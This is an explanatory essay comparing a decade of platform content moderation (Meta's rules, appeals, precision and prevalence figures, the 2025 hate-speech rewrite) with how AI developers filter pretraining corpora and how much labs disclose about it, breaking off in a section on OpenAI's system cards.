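# What a decade of platform content moderation teaches about filtering AI training data

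## What do platform moderation and pretraining filters have in common?

Content moderation means deciding which posts, pictures and accounts may stay on an online platform. Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and their competitors have done this at enormous scale for more than a decade, using written rules, software and thousands of paid reviewers. The companies and institutes that build AI models now make comparable decisions about the text and images their models learn from. A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when it learns to predict a very large body of text called the corpus. Most open corpora come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of the archive is spam, pornography, abuse or leftover menus and page headers, so developers use automatic filters to keep or drop each document before training begins.

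In both fields, people set rules for what should be removed, software scores a huge number of items, and a cut-off score determines what happens to each one. Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's AI safety staff, describes all of platform safety as serving one decision, whether content stays up or comes down. A pretraining filter makes the same kind of decision about each document, so it can fail in the same two ways, by over-removal (dropping what the rule, properly applied, would keep) and by under-removal (keeping what the rule would drop).

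### How a platform handles a post

Moderation starts with a written policy. According to *Content Moderation Techniques*, a teaching primer from Northeastern University, policies usually combine broad commitments, such as to free expression, with bans on particular kinds of content, and platforms keep longer internal guidance that users never see. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes its policy as the Community Standards.

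Software then looks for posts that break the rules. The simplest tool is a word list. If a post contains a listed term, the software warns the user, refuses the post or silently flags it for a moderator. More capable systems use classifiers, models that learn from posts moderators have already judged and score each new post by how closely it resembles the ones that broke the rules. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes prediction and action as separate steps. One model estimates whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a second system deletes the post, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a reviewer. This technology is very good at finding copies but much worse at nuance. Meta gives the example of a misleading health headline that circulates as a screenshot, followed by an almost identical image in which two changed words make the headline accurate. The software has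 to match loosely enough to catch the screenshot without also deleting the accurate version.

People decide the cases the software is unsure about. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) described automatic removal for posts that were extremely likely to break a rule and human review for cases that needed it, with the reviewers' decisions used to train the software. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers that year, by Northeastern's count. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) sets out a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", under which people still write the policies, test the systems and make the decisions with the most serious consequences.

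A removal usually brings a penalty. Meta's *Restricting accounts* lists the penalties for strikes on Facebook: a warning for the first strike, limits on features such as posting in groups for the second through sixth, a one-day ban on creating content for the seventh, and a thirty-day ban for the tenth. The user gets a notice and can usually appeal. Under Meta's *Appealed content*, the removal stands if a reviewer agrees with it. If the reviewer disagrees, another reviewer makes the final decision. A successful appeal restores the post and cancels the strike.

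A platform's appeals process can fall well short of what the platform promises. In March 2026, Meta wrote that people make the final decision when someone appeals against a disabled account. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta's systems were deleting accounts by mistake and that the only appeal was often to more AI.

### How a developer filters a corpus

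*FLUX* (2026) finds that existing Common Crawl pipelines share largely the same core design, although the order of the steps varies and some builders leave steps out. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives unusually full document counts. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl snapshots.

Pretraining filters often start by removing pages based on their web address. The Olmo 3 team dropped pages from a list of spam and adult sites. *WanJuan-CC* (2024), which documents an English web corpus, reports a blocklist of about 13 million domains. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) used only the address to remove adult material, out of concern that classifiers would remove too much writing by minorities and that word lists would remove legal and medical pages.

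Next, a small classifier predicts the language of each page. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier corpus from the Allen Institute, reports keeping pages with an English score of at least 0.5, which removed 61.7% of the data by size. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that the FineWeb corpus used a threshold of 0.65, which about 40% of documents passed.

Word lists work in pretraining filters much as they do on platforms, except that a match leads directly to removal. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found that the most studied case is the Shutterstock list, which rejects any sentence containing one of its terms. The WanJuan-CC team used a list of 36,289 words, left out words likely to delete too much, and relied on classifiers to catch what the list missed.

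A toxicity classifier scores how likely a text is to be abusive or hateful. The Dolma team trained two on hand-labelled comments, one for hate and one for sexual material, and removed every sentence that scored above a set level.

Quality classifiers, by contrast, select pages that resemble a reference set. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* describes the usual method, which is to train a classifier to distinguish a small set of good documents from ordinary web text, score every page, and keep the highest-scoring ones. "Good" therefore means similar to the documents the builders chose, which for Olmo 3 included plain-language answers from a Reddit forum and conversations with chatbots. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over Common Crawl samples, two quality filters removed between 11% and 45% of the mentions of known people, depending on the filter and the group, while none of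 three toxicity classifiers removed as much as 1%. A page is thus much more likely to be removed because it doesn't resemble the reference set than because it was classified as toxic.

The last standard step is removing duplicates, which the Olmo 3 team did before scoring quality. After the checks on address, length, spam and language, 38.8 billion documents remained. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, removing near-copies left 9.8 billion, and a pass for repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The final training mix drew on 3.15 billion of these, about one in eighty of the original documents, and most of the steps that reduced the number had nothing to do with harm.

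### Threshold, precision, recall and prevalence

A classifier gives each item a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which items are removed. Suppose 1% of the documents in a million-document corpus break a rule. At the chosen threshold, a toxicity classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
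| Follows the rule | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

Recall, the share of rule-breaking documents that the classifier caught, is 9,000 of 10,000, or 90%. Precision, the share of removals that were right, is 9,000 of 28,800, or about 31%. Prevalence, the share of rule-breaking material left afterwards, is 1,000 of 971,200, or about 0.1%, down from 1%. The filter did what its builders wanted, but more than two thirds of the documents it removed broke no rule. This happened because 2% of the 990,000 acceptable documents is more than 90% of the 10,000 rule-breaking ones. If 20% of the documents broke the rule, the same classifier with the same error rates would reach a precision of 92%. Precision therefore depends on the material as well as the classifier, so a figure from one corpus is a poor guide to precision on another.

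Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Suppose a higher threshold catches only 70% of the bad documents but wrongly flags just 0.2% of the rest. The filter then removes 7,000 bad documents and 1,980 good ones. Precision rises to 78%, but the number of bad documents left in triples to 3,000.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026. To match the Facebook figure at the same recall, the classifier in the worked example would have to cut its wrong removals from 19,800 to about 890. Meta estimates precision by having people label a sample of the content it acted on, according to its *Precision* page.

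Meta also estimates prevalence from a labelled sample. Its *Prevalence* defines the measure as the share of views that showed violating content, because a post can reach a million people or nobody. A corpus has no viewers, so the nearest equivalent is the share of documents or of text. Human labelling matters because a classifier cannot find the cases it missed. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, acknowledges that a training pool with "0%" unsafe images is at 0% only according to the labelling system used to build it.

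Developers have chosen different points on this trade-off. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes filtering the image generator's training data with thresholds that favour recall over precision. The filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, mostly images that broke no rule. The Dolma team tried two thresholds. The strict one removed 29.1–34.9% of the text and generally gave better models. The team adopted the lenient one, which removed 5.5–7.3%, because they needed more text.

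*Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, sets the threshold by quota, removing the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. A quota is simple to apply, but it stays the same however much toxic material a language contains. If 1% of a language's documents are toxic, at least 80% of the documents removed are not toxic. If 10% are toxic, at least half of the toxic documents remain in the training data.

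People who review the text that filters flag often disagree with the decision to flag it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters over Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin, then had two annotators judge 500 of them. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters had flagged. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this result does not estimate precision for the web at large. It does suggest that the 31% in the worked example is not unreasonably pessimistic.

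### Tools that passed from moderation to data filtering

Platform moderation and pretraining filters share some tools. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) names the moderation tools that dataset builders rely on: word lists, Perspective (a service that scores comments for toxicity) and HateBERT, a classifier trained on text from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. DeepMind used Google's SafeSearch for its Gopher model, according to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024). Schools used UT1, a popular list of sites, to control pupils' internet access before *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) applied it to Common Crawl. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a German model for phones, still uses the list.

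Developers of pretraining filters sometimes reuse platforms' moderation decisions as well as their tools. For the Reddit portion of its corpus, the Dolma team discarded every post that moderators had removed, and everything from 26,123 communities that were banned or sexually explicit. The team did not recheck the moderators' decisions, so any mistakes carried over into the corpus.

### Where the two practices differ

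A moderator decides whether a platform will host one person's post. A corpus builder cares about how many pages together affect a model, and has little interest in any single page, which stays on the web whatever the filter does. Wrongly dropping one page hardly affects the model, but consistently misjudging one kind of page does. The damage therefore falls on a subject or a group of speakers and is visible only in aggregate.

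Nobody tells a page's owner when a filter removes the page from training data. When Facebook removes a post, the user gets a notice and has a reason to complain, and complaints are one way a platform learns of its errors. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to keep out, but they have no way to ask for their pages to stay in a corpus. The Apertus team applied the January 2025 versions of these files retroactively to pages collected since 2013, which removed about 8% of its English text and 4% of its text in other languages.

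Removal is also rare on platforms but normal when building a training corpus. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put removals at less than 1% of the content produced that quarter. For Olmo 3, more than 95% of crawled documents were removed, and at that rate a missing page doesn't indicate that anything went wrong.

Platforms also know more about each item. Forum AI describes how users defeated early classifiers by misspelling slurs and putting text inside images, and how safety teams then turned to behaviour: a misinformation classifier might make little use of a post's content and rely mainly on how fast and in what pattern people reshared it. A web crawl doesn't record how people shared a page, so a pretraining filter has only the URL and the text to work with.

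Meta can restore a post it removed by mistake, but a developer who wants to return filtered text to a finished model has to train the model further. How hard that is remains debatable. OpenAI justified its aggressive thresholds by arguing that teaching a model something new later is much easier than making it forget. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) likewise finds that a developer could train filtered science back in fairly efficiently, without starting from scratch. Both arguments concern material that the developer removed on purpose and can identify. To restore the 19,800 harmless documents in the worked example, someone would first have to notice that they were missing.

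Developers are much better placed than platforms to test a filtering decision, because they can train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. OpenAI did this with an earlier image model, keeping the settings identical. The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended, but it also drew almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", a much stronger skew than in the unfiltered model. The Dolma team made similar comparisons with small language models, and the Olmo 3 team trained many tiny ones to choose the proportions of its data mix.

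Platforms can seldom run such a clean test. Meta compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment, which measures agreement with the reviewers but not how a different rule would have affected users. Users talk to one another and adapt to whatever the rule is, so there is no second Facebook, unaffected by the rule, for comparison. Still, comparing two models shows only the differences that someone thought to measure. The Dolma comparisons relied on general benchmarks such as HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings for short passages. Scores on such benchmarks may not change at all when a filter removes a small community's writing from the corpus.

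## How did platforms' written rules change, and what forced the changes?

Users quickly notice when their posts disappear, and some are backed by a newspaper or a government. Their complaints forced many of the changes that Facebook, YouTube and Twitter made to their written rules. The platforms made other changes because it was hard to get thousands of reviewers to reach the same verdict.

### From judgement calls to detailed rules

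In 2008, Facebook's rulebook for moderators was a single page. It listed things to delete, such as nudity and Hitler. The investigative newsroom ProPublica later reported that the page ended with the instruction "Take down anything else that makes you feel uncomfortable."

YouTube started in much the same way. In mid-2006 the ten people who handled violations of its terms worked from a one-page list. Nicole Wong, the Google lawyer who took charge of YouTube's policies that autumn, soon had to judge two videos of Saddam Hussein's execution that both broke the guidelines. She kept the grainy footage of the hanging for its historical value and removed the video of his corpse as gratuitous. In 2007 YouTube took down an untitled video of men beating someone in a cell. Journalists and protesters explained that it documented police abuse in Egypt, so Wong's team restored it and wrote another exception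 to the rule on violence.

Legal theorists call loose instructions like these standards, as opposed to rules. "Don't drive too fast" is a standard, while a 65 mph speed limit is a rule. A standard adapts well to individual cases if the people applying it agree on what "too fast" means. A rule takes little effort to apply and produces the same result whoever applies it, but it will penalise some harmless drivers and miss some dangerous ones, which in moderation correspond to over-removal and under-removal.

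Facebook could manage with a standard while its moderators were recent graduates in California who resembled its users. By 2010 its users were spread around the world, and the company had opened review operations in Dublin and Hyderabad. Dave Willner, who joined the content team in 2008 and later ran it, expected that even forty college students would disagree about which posts were racist. To solve this, he replaced each value judgement with something a stranger could see in the post. In his example, moderators can reliably delete photos of orange hats but not photos of ugly clothes. His first full set of rules, written largely in 2009, ran to about 15,000 words.

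The experience of one group of new reviewers in India suggests that Willner was right. Facebook gave them a list of visible features that made a picture too sexual, but ended it with a version of the old catch-all, an instruction to remove anything else that felt pornographic. Within a day or two they were deleting photographs of open-mouthed kissing.

Facebook treated a threat as credible if it gave three of four details: time, place, method and target. A post about stabbing a named woman at a fraternity party gives three. A post about blowing up the planet on New Year's Eve arguably does too, but it didn't count because the threat also had to be possible to carry out. For hate speech, Facebook's policy team distinguished between people and institutions, so in 2012 "I hate Islam" was allowed and "I hate Muslims" was not. Slurs were harder to write rules for. Jud Hoffman, who managed the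 team, thought a total ban on the N-word would be insensitive to Black Americans, but Facebook didn't want people using it as abuse.

In 2012 a contract moderator leaked an outsourcing firm's version of Facebook's rules. It opened with a list of changes since the previous edition, so reviewers had a version history years before users did. It also told reviewers to make no exception for graphic news pictures.

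Twitter adopted detailed rules later than Facebook, and did so because its lack of rules was driving people away rather than because of its size. At first, its policy was to leave users' posts alone except in limited circumstances, and it had no internal process for reviewing them. It came under pressure to change in 2014, when anonymous users ran a campaign of threats against women in the video game industry. Slow growth, which many people blamed on abuse, later added to the pressure. In 2015 Twitter banned the promotion of violence against people because of traits such as race or religion, and at the end of that year it gathered its scattered policies into one document.

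### The "Napalm girl" photograph

A rule about what a reviewer can see in a picture works badly when the picture's importance comes from its context. Nick Ut's 1972 photograph for the Associated Press shows a nine-year-old Vietnamese girl running naked from a napalm attack. In September 2016 the Norwegian author Tom Egeland posted it on Facebook, which removed it and suspended his account. Facebook also deleted the picture when the newspaper *Aftenposten* posted it, and again when Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, did. *Aftenposten*'s editor responded with a front-page open letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

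Facebook first defended the rule. A spokesman quoted in Fortune (2016) accepted that the photograph was iconic but said it was difficult to allow one picture of a nude child and forbid others. This was a fair account of how rules work, since no visible feature separates Ut's photograph from pictures that Facebook had good reason to delete. Facebook reversed its decision after users posted the photograph in protest. According to DW's *Facebook reverses 'napalm girl' decision* (2016), the company now reasoned that the value of letting people share a historic image outweighed the value of protecting the community by removing it. After seven years of replacing standards with rules, Facebook had to correct a rule by applying a standard, which meant weighing one value against another.

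Fortune (2016) reported that in October the company told a meeting of Norwegian editors it would begin to allow more items of public importance even if they broke its rules. Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content* traces the resulting "newsworthiness allowance" to the criticism over the photograph. Reviewers refer posts that might qualify to the content policy team, which weighs the public interest against the risk of harm. The team considers, among other things, whether the country is at war or holding an election and whether its press is free. It can attach a warning screen or restrict the post to adults. It did both for a video of alleged police brutality in Colombia in which a slur was audible in the background.

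Meta rarely uses the allowance. It documented 68 decisions in the year to June 2022, then 69, 32 and 44 in the following years. Twenty of the most recent 44 involved politicians' posts. Six of the 44 covered something broader than a single post, such as a phrase, so the count understates the number of posts affected. The count is still tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of items people post on Facebook and Instagram every quarter.

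The legal scholar Kate Klonick, who spent two years studying how platforms moderate, told ProPublica that Facebook had probably deleted the photograph thousands of times before. The 2016 deletion differed in who complained about it. Klonick feared that celebrities and world leaders had disproportionate power to change the rules. Publicity also worked on a smaller scale for the activist Leslie Mac, who said of Facebook, "If you get publicity, they clean it right up." The company had restored Mac's account and apologised after a technology news site wrote about it.

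### The leaks of 2017

By 2017 users could read Facebook's public Community Standards but not the detailed rules that reviewers applied. Facebook usually didn't tell people which rule they had broken, and it accepted appeals only when it had removed a whole profile, group or page. That spring, *The Guardian* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* used leaked documents to describe Facebook's guidance on graphic violence, revenge pornography and self-harm.

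In June 2017, *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017) described a post by the US congressman Clay Higgins that called for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims. Facebook left it up, but its reviewers removed a post in which the poet and activist Didi Delgado wrote that all white people are racist, and they disabled Delgado's account for seven days. Documents ProPublica obtained for the story explained both decisions. One training slide included a question about which group the hate speech rules protected, and the correct answer was white men, not female drivers or black children.

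Facebook had a list of protected categories, including race, sex, religion and national origin. When a post attacked a group defined by two traits, Facebook protected the group only if both traits were on the list. Otherwise the group was a "subset", and users could say much more about it. White men were protected because race and sex were both listed, while black children were not because age was missing from the list, as ProPublica confirmed in a follow-up. Facebook has since changed how it treats some of these groups.

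| Group attacked | Traits | 2017 rule | Current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | Race, sex | Protected | Protected |
| Black children | Race, age | Not protected | Protected, because age counts alongside another protected trait |
| Female drivers | Sex, driving | Not protected | Possibly some protection, as for an occupation |
| Radicalised Muslims | Religion, extremism | Not protected | Not protected if they are described as violent or as a minority of Muslims |

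Someone familiar with the decision told ProPublica that Facebook had excluded subsets of protected groups from protection because groups such as female drivers didn't seem especially sensitive and the default was to allow speech. The exclusion is sensible enough for drivers, but Facebook apparently never worked through the other pairs of traits it would cover. Facebook's weekly audits of every reviewer's work checked whether reviewers were applying the rules consistently. They couldn't have exposed this problem, because a reviewer who allowed an attack on black children was applying the rule correctly.

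The slide provoked two separate objections. The law professor Danielle Citron objected to the principle of treating all races and sexes alike, which in Citron's view protects the people who least need it. Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy, replied that the company wanted consistent standards for a worldwide community and that the outcomes would not always be perfect. People can reasonably disagree about that principle. The second objection, to the gap around black children, is easier to resolve, because adding age to the list closes the gap without giving up equal treatment. Facebook later did roughly that.

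The documents also showed how Facebook changed its rules in response to events. When large numbers of Syrian refugees reached Europe, Facebook made migrants a "quasi-protected" category. Reviewers had to remove calls for violence against them and the worst dehumanising language, but not milder insults. A user could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth". Another exception allowed people to say that Nazis should go to a concentration camp, on the grounds that Nazis are a hate group.

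Mark Zuckerberg could override Facebook's written rules. After the Paris attacks of 2015, Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, posted a call to stop Muslims from entering the United States. The documents indicated that this broke the rule against calls for exclusion, but Zuckerberg decided to leave the post up as part of political debate. A person close to the decision suggested that the subset rule might have allowed the post anyway, since Muslim immigrants are a subset of Muslims.

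European governments were meanwhile pushing for faster removal. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had agreed with the European Union to review most valid complaints about illegal hate speech within a day. The first audit found that they reviewed 40% of complaints in that time and removed the content in 28%. Germany was considering fines of up to 50 million euros. Some critics said Facebook deleted too little and others said it deleted the wrong things, but neither group could check its rules.

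### A public rulebook

In April 2018 Facebook published the guidelines its reviewers used and began accepting appeals over individual posts. Readers could then follow changes to the rules. Meta's change log for its hate speech policy lists 25 dated versions between May 2018 and February 2024, 14 of them from 2019 and 2020. One is dated 12 October 2020, the day Facebook banned Holocaust denial, which it had knowingly allowed for more than a decade.

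The published policy sorts attacks into tiers. In the February 2024 version, Tier 1 covered the most severe attacks: comparing people to vermin, filth or disease, calling them criminals, wishing them harm, and using slurs. Tier 2 covered insults, expressions of contempt, cursing and calls for exclusion. The policy protects migrants and refugees only from Tier 1 attacks, so moving a type of attack to Tier 2 removes their protection from it, even though the policy still lists it.

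By 2024 the policy had six features that make a rulebook usable by people who didn't write it, almost none of which were in the one-page list of 2008.

| Feature | Its use | Example from Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Reviewers share one meaning for a term | A slur is a word that inherently creates exclusion and intimidation because of a protected trait |
| Examples | Reviewers can match a new post to a settled case | "Cockroaches" as a banned comparison |
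| Exceptions | The rule spares posts it was never meant to catch | Quoting a slur in order to condemn it |
| Reasons | Readers can tell whether the rule serves its purpose | People speak more freely when nobody attacks them for who they are |
| Version history | Readers can see what changed and when | Dated versions with changes marked |
| An owner | Someone decides hard cases and repairs the text | The content policy team |

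Each of these features responds to a failure. Reviewers in India deleted pictures of kissing because the catch-all rule had no definition. YouTube took down evidence of police abuse because its rules had no exception for it yet. The case of the black children shows that a precise definition can still be wrong, and that someone with the authority to fix definitions has to test them on difficult examples. Of these features, an owner is the one that published rules can least guarantee. Facebook had a policy team in 2015, but Zuckerberg made the decision on Trump's post.

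### Meta's rewrite of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Zuckerberg (2025) announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* that Meta would return to its "roots around free expression", and complained that governments and established media had pushed for more and more censorship. Meta dropped its fact-checkers in the United States, rewrote its hate speech rules, and changed how it enforced all but its most serious rules.

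Meta's software had scanned for every type of violation. It would now look for illegal and high-severity material, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and Meta would generally wait for a user's report before acting on anything less severe. Meta would also set a much higher threshold for removing a post. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would miss more harmful material but delete fewer innocent posts. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, estimated in an accompanying post that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, which corresponds to a precision of 80% to 90%.

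Meta's *Hateful conduct* shows the text that Meta deleted and added when it renamed the policy and cut it heavily. Meta dropped the bans on describing women as household objects or property and on calling transgender or non-binary people "it", but kept the ban on comparing Black people to farm equipment, moving it to another line. Citing political and religious debate, it began allowing users to allege mental illness on the basis of gender or sexual orientation. It also began allowing them to argue that the army, the police or teaching should exclude people by gender.

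Some less conspicuous edits matter as much. Meta used to put comparisons to filth and accusations of ordinary crime in Tier 1. The nearest equivalents, insults about dirtiness and allegations of "basic criminality", are now in Tier 2, which does not cover immigration status. On the wording alone, a user may now call migrants filth or thieves, and the old distinction between "filthy" and "filth" no longer matters. Meta also deleted "I hate" and "I despise" from its examples of contempt. The policy's introduction still lists "expressions of contempt or disgust" as something Meta removes, so a reader can't tell whether "I hate Muslims", the textbook violation of 2012, breaks the rule today.

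Meta's argument about mistakes supports the new thresholds much better than the new wording. A removal is a mistake only if the post followed the rules, so a high rate of mistakes is a reason to apply the existing rules more carefully, not to permit what they forbade. Zuckerberg defended the new wording on different grounds, arguing that the restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender were out of touch with mainstream opinion. Enforcement figures cannot settle whether to accept that argument, because it depends on how much weight one gives to open political argument and how much to the people the insults target.

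Inserra (2025), in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, praised Meta's looser policies and its effort to reduce mistakes, while accepting that a private company may moderate as it likes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, was more guarded. It was encouraged that Meta had admitted to errors by its automated systems, but noted reports that some of them had censored LGBTQ+ content, and hoped the relief would extend beyond the political topics then in the news.

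Critics attacked the process as well as the substance. Daring Fireball (2025) complained that Meta gave no examples of posts it had wrongly removed and would now allow, so readers couldn't tell whether the platforms would change dramatically or hardly at all. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* suggested that Meta's reliance on users' reports might be the most important change. It also mocked Meta's plan to move moderation teams from California to Texas to escape a perception of liberal bias, since Meta already had teams in Texas and Zuckerberg, not the moderators, had set the policies.

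Tech Policy Press went through the new text clause by clause and objected to its allowing insults against women, immigrants and transgender people. Another of its objections mistakenly treated as new an exemption for groups "described as having carried out violent or sexual crimes" or making up less than half of a larger group. Meta's February 2024 version already contained nearly the same exemption, which descended from the 2017 subset rule. Anyone can check this because Meta keeps the old versions online, which is a good argument for a public version history even when the changes are unpopular.

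### Results since the rewrite

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75% since the effort began. In the third quarter, Meta published worldwide precision for the first time, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the first half of 2026, Instagram's precision had caught up with Facebook's. A software bug more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

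The number of mistakes fell much more than precision improved. Suppose Meta had made 1,000 removals and 15%, or 150, were wrong. A 75% cut in mistakes would leave about 38. If 9% of removals were still wrong, as on Facebook in 2026, 38 mistakes would mean only about 420 removals. On these figures, Meta would have achieved much of its reduction in mistakes by removing less than half as much. The calculation is rough because it combines an American count with worldwide percentages. But Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* also found a significant drop in removals for hateful content in Meta's figures for the first quarter of 2025.

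Although Meta removes less, it reports that the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts has stayed about level in most categories. Among the exceptions, violent and graphic content on Facebook went from about 0.19% of views in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.15% in the fourth, then to 0.20% by the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributed the rise to world events. Nudity on Facebook fell from about 0.10% to 0.07% of views over the first half of 2026, after Meta used large language models to find posts its older systems missed.

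For hate speech, however, a steady prevalence figure is weak evidence. Prevalence counts posts that break the current rules, and in January 2025 Meta stopped banning whole types of insult. Those insults could become much more common without affecting the figure. An outside count with a fixed definition would avoid this problem, and the outside findings are considerably worse than Meta's. *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (eNCA, 2026) describes a watchdog's finding that violent threats against American politicians, including explicit calls for murder, had risen steeply. Meta never allowed calls for murder, so the new wording can't directly explain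 that rise. Weaker enforcement could explain it, but so could an angrier political climate, which a before-and-after comparison does not rule out.

The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, tested the reporting system Meta now relies on. In January and February 2026, its researchers used Instagram's ordinary reporting tool to flag 150 accounts and 103 posts they judged hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 7% of them, or about 18 of the 253, according to Israel National News. The League chose the material itself and published the result before a vote of Meta's shareholders, so the figure doesn't measure how Instagram treats reports in general. It does suggest that user reports are a poor substitute for automatic detection, at least for this sort of material. Meta disputes the broader charge that its 2025 policy changes fueled a rise in antisemitic content (The Jerusalem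 Post, *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*). In one case, the Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews some of Meta's decisions, found hate speech against refugees in a deepfake video that Meta had decided to leave up (*AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*).

Meta's figures are also becoming harder to compare over time. Meta attributed much of the rise in nudity, violence and bullying in late 2025 to new training for its reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples behind the prevalence estimates. In March 2026 it said AI tools would help measure prevalence from its next report. Within eighteen months Meta had changed its rules, its enforcement and how it measured prevalence, so the figures can't show how much any one of those changes affected what users see.

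## What do AI labs publish about what they filter out?

The companies with the strongest models describe their pretraining filters in a sentence or two, and OpenAI's descriptions have become vaguer over time. Outsiders can't examine the filters behind Claude or GPT-6 the way they can examine the rules Meta's reviewers apply, which anyone can now read, compare with earlier versions and challenge. Academic and non-profit projects publish their filters in full, as code. This is far more useful than publishing nothing, but code is a poor substitute for a written rule. Some of the most specific written limits on training data come from a Chinese standards committee.

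### A survey of 55 technical reports

Stranisci and Hardmeier started with models that ranked high on six public leaderboards, chosen so that the sample would include older and smaller models as well as chatbots. They followed references from those models' technical reports to further papers, for a total of 55 documents. They searched each one for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "hate", then sorted the developers' descriptions into eight strategies.

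| Strategy | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Trains only on material with an established reputation | BERT, trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books |
| Document seeding | Picks web pages by some sign of approval | OpenWebText, built from links that Reddit users had upvoted at least three times |
| Quality classifier | Keeps pages that resemble a reference set | GPT-3 |
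| Toxicity classifier | Removes text that a model scores as abusive | Dolma |
| Rules | Removes text that contains listed words or fits simple patterns | C4, Google's 2020 corpus |
| Web address blocklist | Removes everything from listed sites | Falcon |
| People in the process | Asks people to choose sources or label examples | ROOTS, the corpus behind the BLOOM model |
| Safety policy | Applies the company's own policy and vouches for the result | Gemini |

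The first two strategies select material and remove nothing, and the BERT team did not check for harmful text at all. The last is hardly a strategy. Google wrote that it filtered Gemini's data "based on our policies", so readers know that Google decided what was harmful but not which material it considered harmful.

Llama 3 is in the same group. Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it removed known adult sites and sites ranked as harmful under a variety of its safety standards, although Stranisci and Hardmeier describe it as detecting toxic text for that model without removing it. Meta didn't say which safety standards it used, even though it has one of the world's most detailed public rulebooks for content moderation.

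The survey found no mention of harm filtering for ten models: Alpaca, Claude (the 2023 version), GPT-4, Zephyr, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2, Jamba, Mixtral, Nova and Reka. Three of these don't belong on the list. Alpaca and Zephyr are adaptations of other developers' models, so their makers had no pretraining corpus to filter. For GPT-4, OpenAI described a filter for erotic text in the system card (a report on a model's safety tests and safeguards) that it published with the technical report. The developers of the other seven may have filtered their data without saying so, but readers have no way to find out.

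The survey also found that newer reports give less detail than those of a few years earlier. Stranisci and Hardmeier describe a first generation of models whose developers didn't consider harmful text, then a second whose developers built filters and released them for others to study. They credit the change to a 2021 critique of language models by Emily Bender and colleagues, though the dates don't quite fit, since their main example of openness, C4, came out in 2020. The later decline is easier to see, because developers still fill in the standard documentation templates but with very general statements, and most do not release their filtering scripts.

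Google's report on Gemma, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, is the survey's main example. "We filter the pre-training dataset to reduce the risk of unwanted or unsafe ..." Google wrote, adding that it used simple rules and classifiers to remove "harmful or low-quality content". Removing harmful content and removing low-quality content are very different decisions, and in Stranisci and Hardmeier's own tests, quality filters removed many times as much text as toxicity classifiers did. A reader of the Gemma report can't tell whether Google removed mostly abuse or mostly clumsy writing, which would affect quite different people.

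### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish in 2026

The newest models in the survey date from about the end of 2024. OpenAI's documents have also become less detailed since 2023.

The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that OpenAI used its own classifiers and a word list to find and remove documents likely to contain inappropriate erotic text. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) names a filtering tool, the Moderation API, which OpenAI also offers to outside developers for checking text against its policies. It lists child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence, and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as targets. Both cards state what the filters were for, but neither gives a threshold or the amount removed. The passage on training data in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is shorter. It states that the data went through OpenAI's processing pipeline,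 "including to reduce personal information", and names no other target.

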